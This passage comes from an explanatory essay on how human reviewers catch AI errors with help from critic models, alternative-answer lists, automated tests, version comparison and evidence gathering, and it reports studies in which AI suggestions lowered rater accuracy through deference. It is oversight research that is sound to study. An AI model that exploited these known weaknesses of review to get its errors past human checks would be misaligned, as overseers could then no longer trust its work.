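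Help could also mislead people when the model could answer correctly by itself. Gemini alone correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years, but raters saw only its smaller questions and some of their answers. Each of the three raters started from a different fact Gemini suggested, and each named a different wrong director.

On a set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. Sonnet had no web search. Raters without its help may have looked answers up, while those given candidates just chose one and missed corrections they would have found online. This explanation is a guess, because nobody recorded who searched the web.

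These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Deference is still a likely explanation, because wrong recommendations made doctors less accurate in the randomised trial. The size of the effect in ordinary work is much less certain, because the researchers chose datasets on which both people and models often fail, and the raters were not specialists. The raters also answered questions instead of reviewing finished work. Since they had to look at every item, the results can't show whether AI help leads reviewers to errors they would otherwise skip.

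The help also differed from a second AI's opinion because it came from the same model whose errors the table counts, so it was likely to repeat them. A different model would share fewer of those errors. But a rater who copied Gemini's answers would still have been right on only about 24% of Sonnet's errors, a smaller share than committees got right without help.

### What each form of help exposes

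A *critic model* reads the work and points out possible errors. For an alien error, pointing it out may be enough, since the accountant who looks at the Lyon entry will see at once what is wrong. For a human-like error, the critic also has to change the reviewer's mind. The invented rates from the three-step example illustrate the difference. Suppose a critic flags 70% of each kind of error, and the reviewer examines everything it flags.

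| | Human-like errors caught | Alien errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 25% | 26% |
| Critic flags 70%, reviewer checks the rest as before | 30% | 68% |
| The same, but explanations raise recognition of flagged human-like errors to 80% | 58% | 68% |
| Critic flags 70% without explanations, reviewer checks nothing else | 22% | 60% |

In the last row, the critic makes review of human-like errors slightly worse, because the reviewer would have examined 80% of them without it. If the reviewer reads only flagged passages, the critic helps with human-like errors only if it flags more than 80% of them, and with alien errors only if it flags more than 30%. On the difficult questions that Shi and colleagues used, Gemini correctly answered only about 24% of those Sonnet got wrong. But a critic could do better than that, because finding a mistake in finished work may be easier than answering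 the question.

Critics also raise false alarms, some for reasons no person would have. Ghanem cites a study of models that look for security flaws in code. Renaming parts of the code changed GPT-4's answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of earlier work, CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs, improved individual people's performance, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

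A *list of alternative answers* could expose a human-like error by showing the reviewer an answer they had not considered, but it did not work well for Shi and colleagues. They looked at items where Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the list included the right answer. Of the raters who picked an answer from the list, only 11% picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both kinds of question had two possible answers, so guessing at random would have been right half the time. The answers were listed in random order, but raters could probably infer Sonnet's ranking from its rationales. In one case, Sonnet argued firmly for the wrong answer and introduced the right one with "one could argue". A list might work better if a different model had to make the strongest case for each answer. It would do little to reveal an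 alien error in a claim the reviewer never examines, because somebody has to decide which claims in a long report need alternatives.

An *automated test* exposes either kind of error if it covers the fault. Ghanem points out that such tools are weak on coverage. Feeding software random inputs will find crashes but not silent data leaks, and code scanners lack a company's rules about who may see which record. A second AI can widen the coverage by writing more tests. If it worked from the official calendar rules, it might test the year 2100 and expose a leap-year error that the programmer and the first model had both made, though the programmer would still have to accept that the test was right.

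Another kind of test compares several AI-written versions of the same program. In an experiment that Ghanem describes, Ron and colleagues had coding agents write 48 versions of a program that Knight and Leveson had used with human programmers. Taking the majority result of three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. Shared failures occurred mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Comparing versions therefore helps with mistakes that only one model makes, whether or not a person would make them, but not with a misreading that most of the models share.

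Recording a human judgement before the AI's answer appears mainly exposes alien errors. Reviewers who already have the right answer will notice the disagreement, while those who share the AI's mistake will record the same wrong answer and have no reason to check it. Ghanem and Shi and colleagues both recommend this order, citing evidence that it reduces overreliance on AI. The recorded answer also remains available if the reviewer later defers to the AI.

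Someone still has to decide which answer to believe. In the Sonnet comparison, only the committee was right on 127 of the 1,000 items, and only Sonnet was right on 155. An organisation that always sided with the committee would therefore lose more right answers than it gained. Shi and colleagues tried to choose automatically, mostly by comparing how confident the person and the model were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources. It may be more useful to treat a disagreement as a reason to look for more evidence than as a vote.

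The method is also too slow for a long document. The accountant won't write down the country of every office before opening the report, and if they do it for only some items, they again have to choose what to check.

A second AI could instead gather evidence without giving a verdict. In an earlier fact-checking study that Shi and colleagues cite, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. For the 60-page report, the second model could put the relevant line of the company register next to each address. The accountant would see "Lyon, France" beside "Lyon, Belgium" and could easily spot the mismatch. For a lesson plan, it could put the results of controlled trials next to the advice on visual learners. The teacher's task is harder, because they have to understand the trials and trust them over a familiar belief. The model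 may also choose the wrong evidence or leave out the passage that matters.
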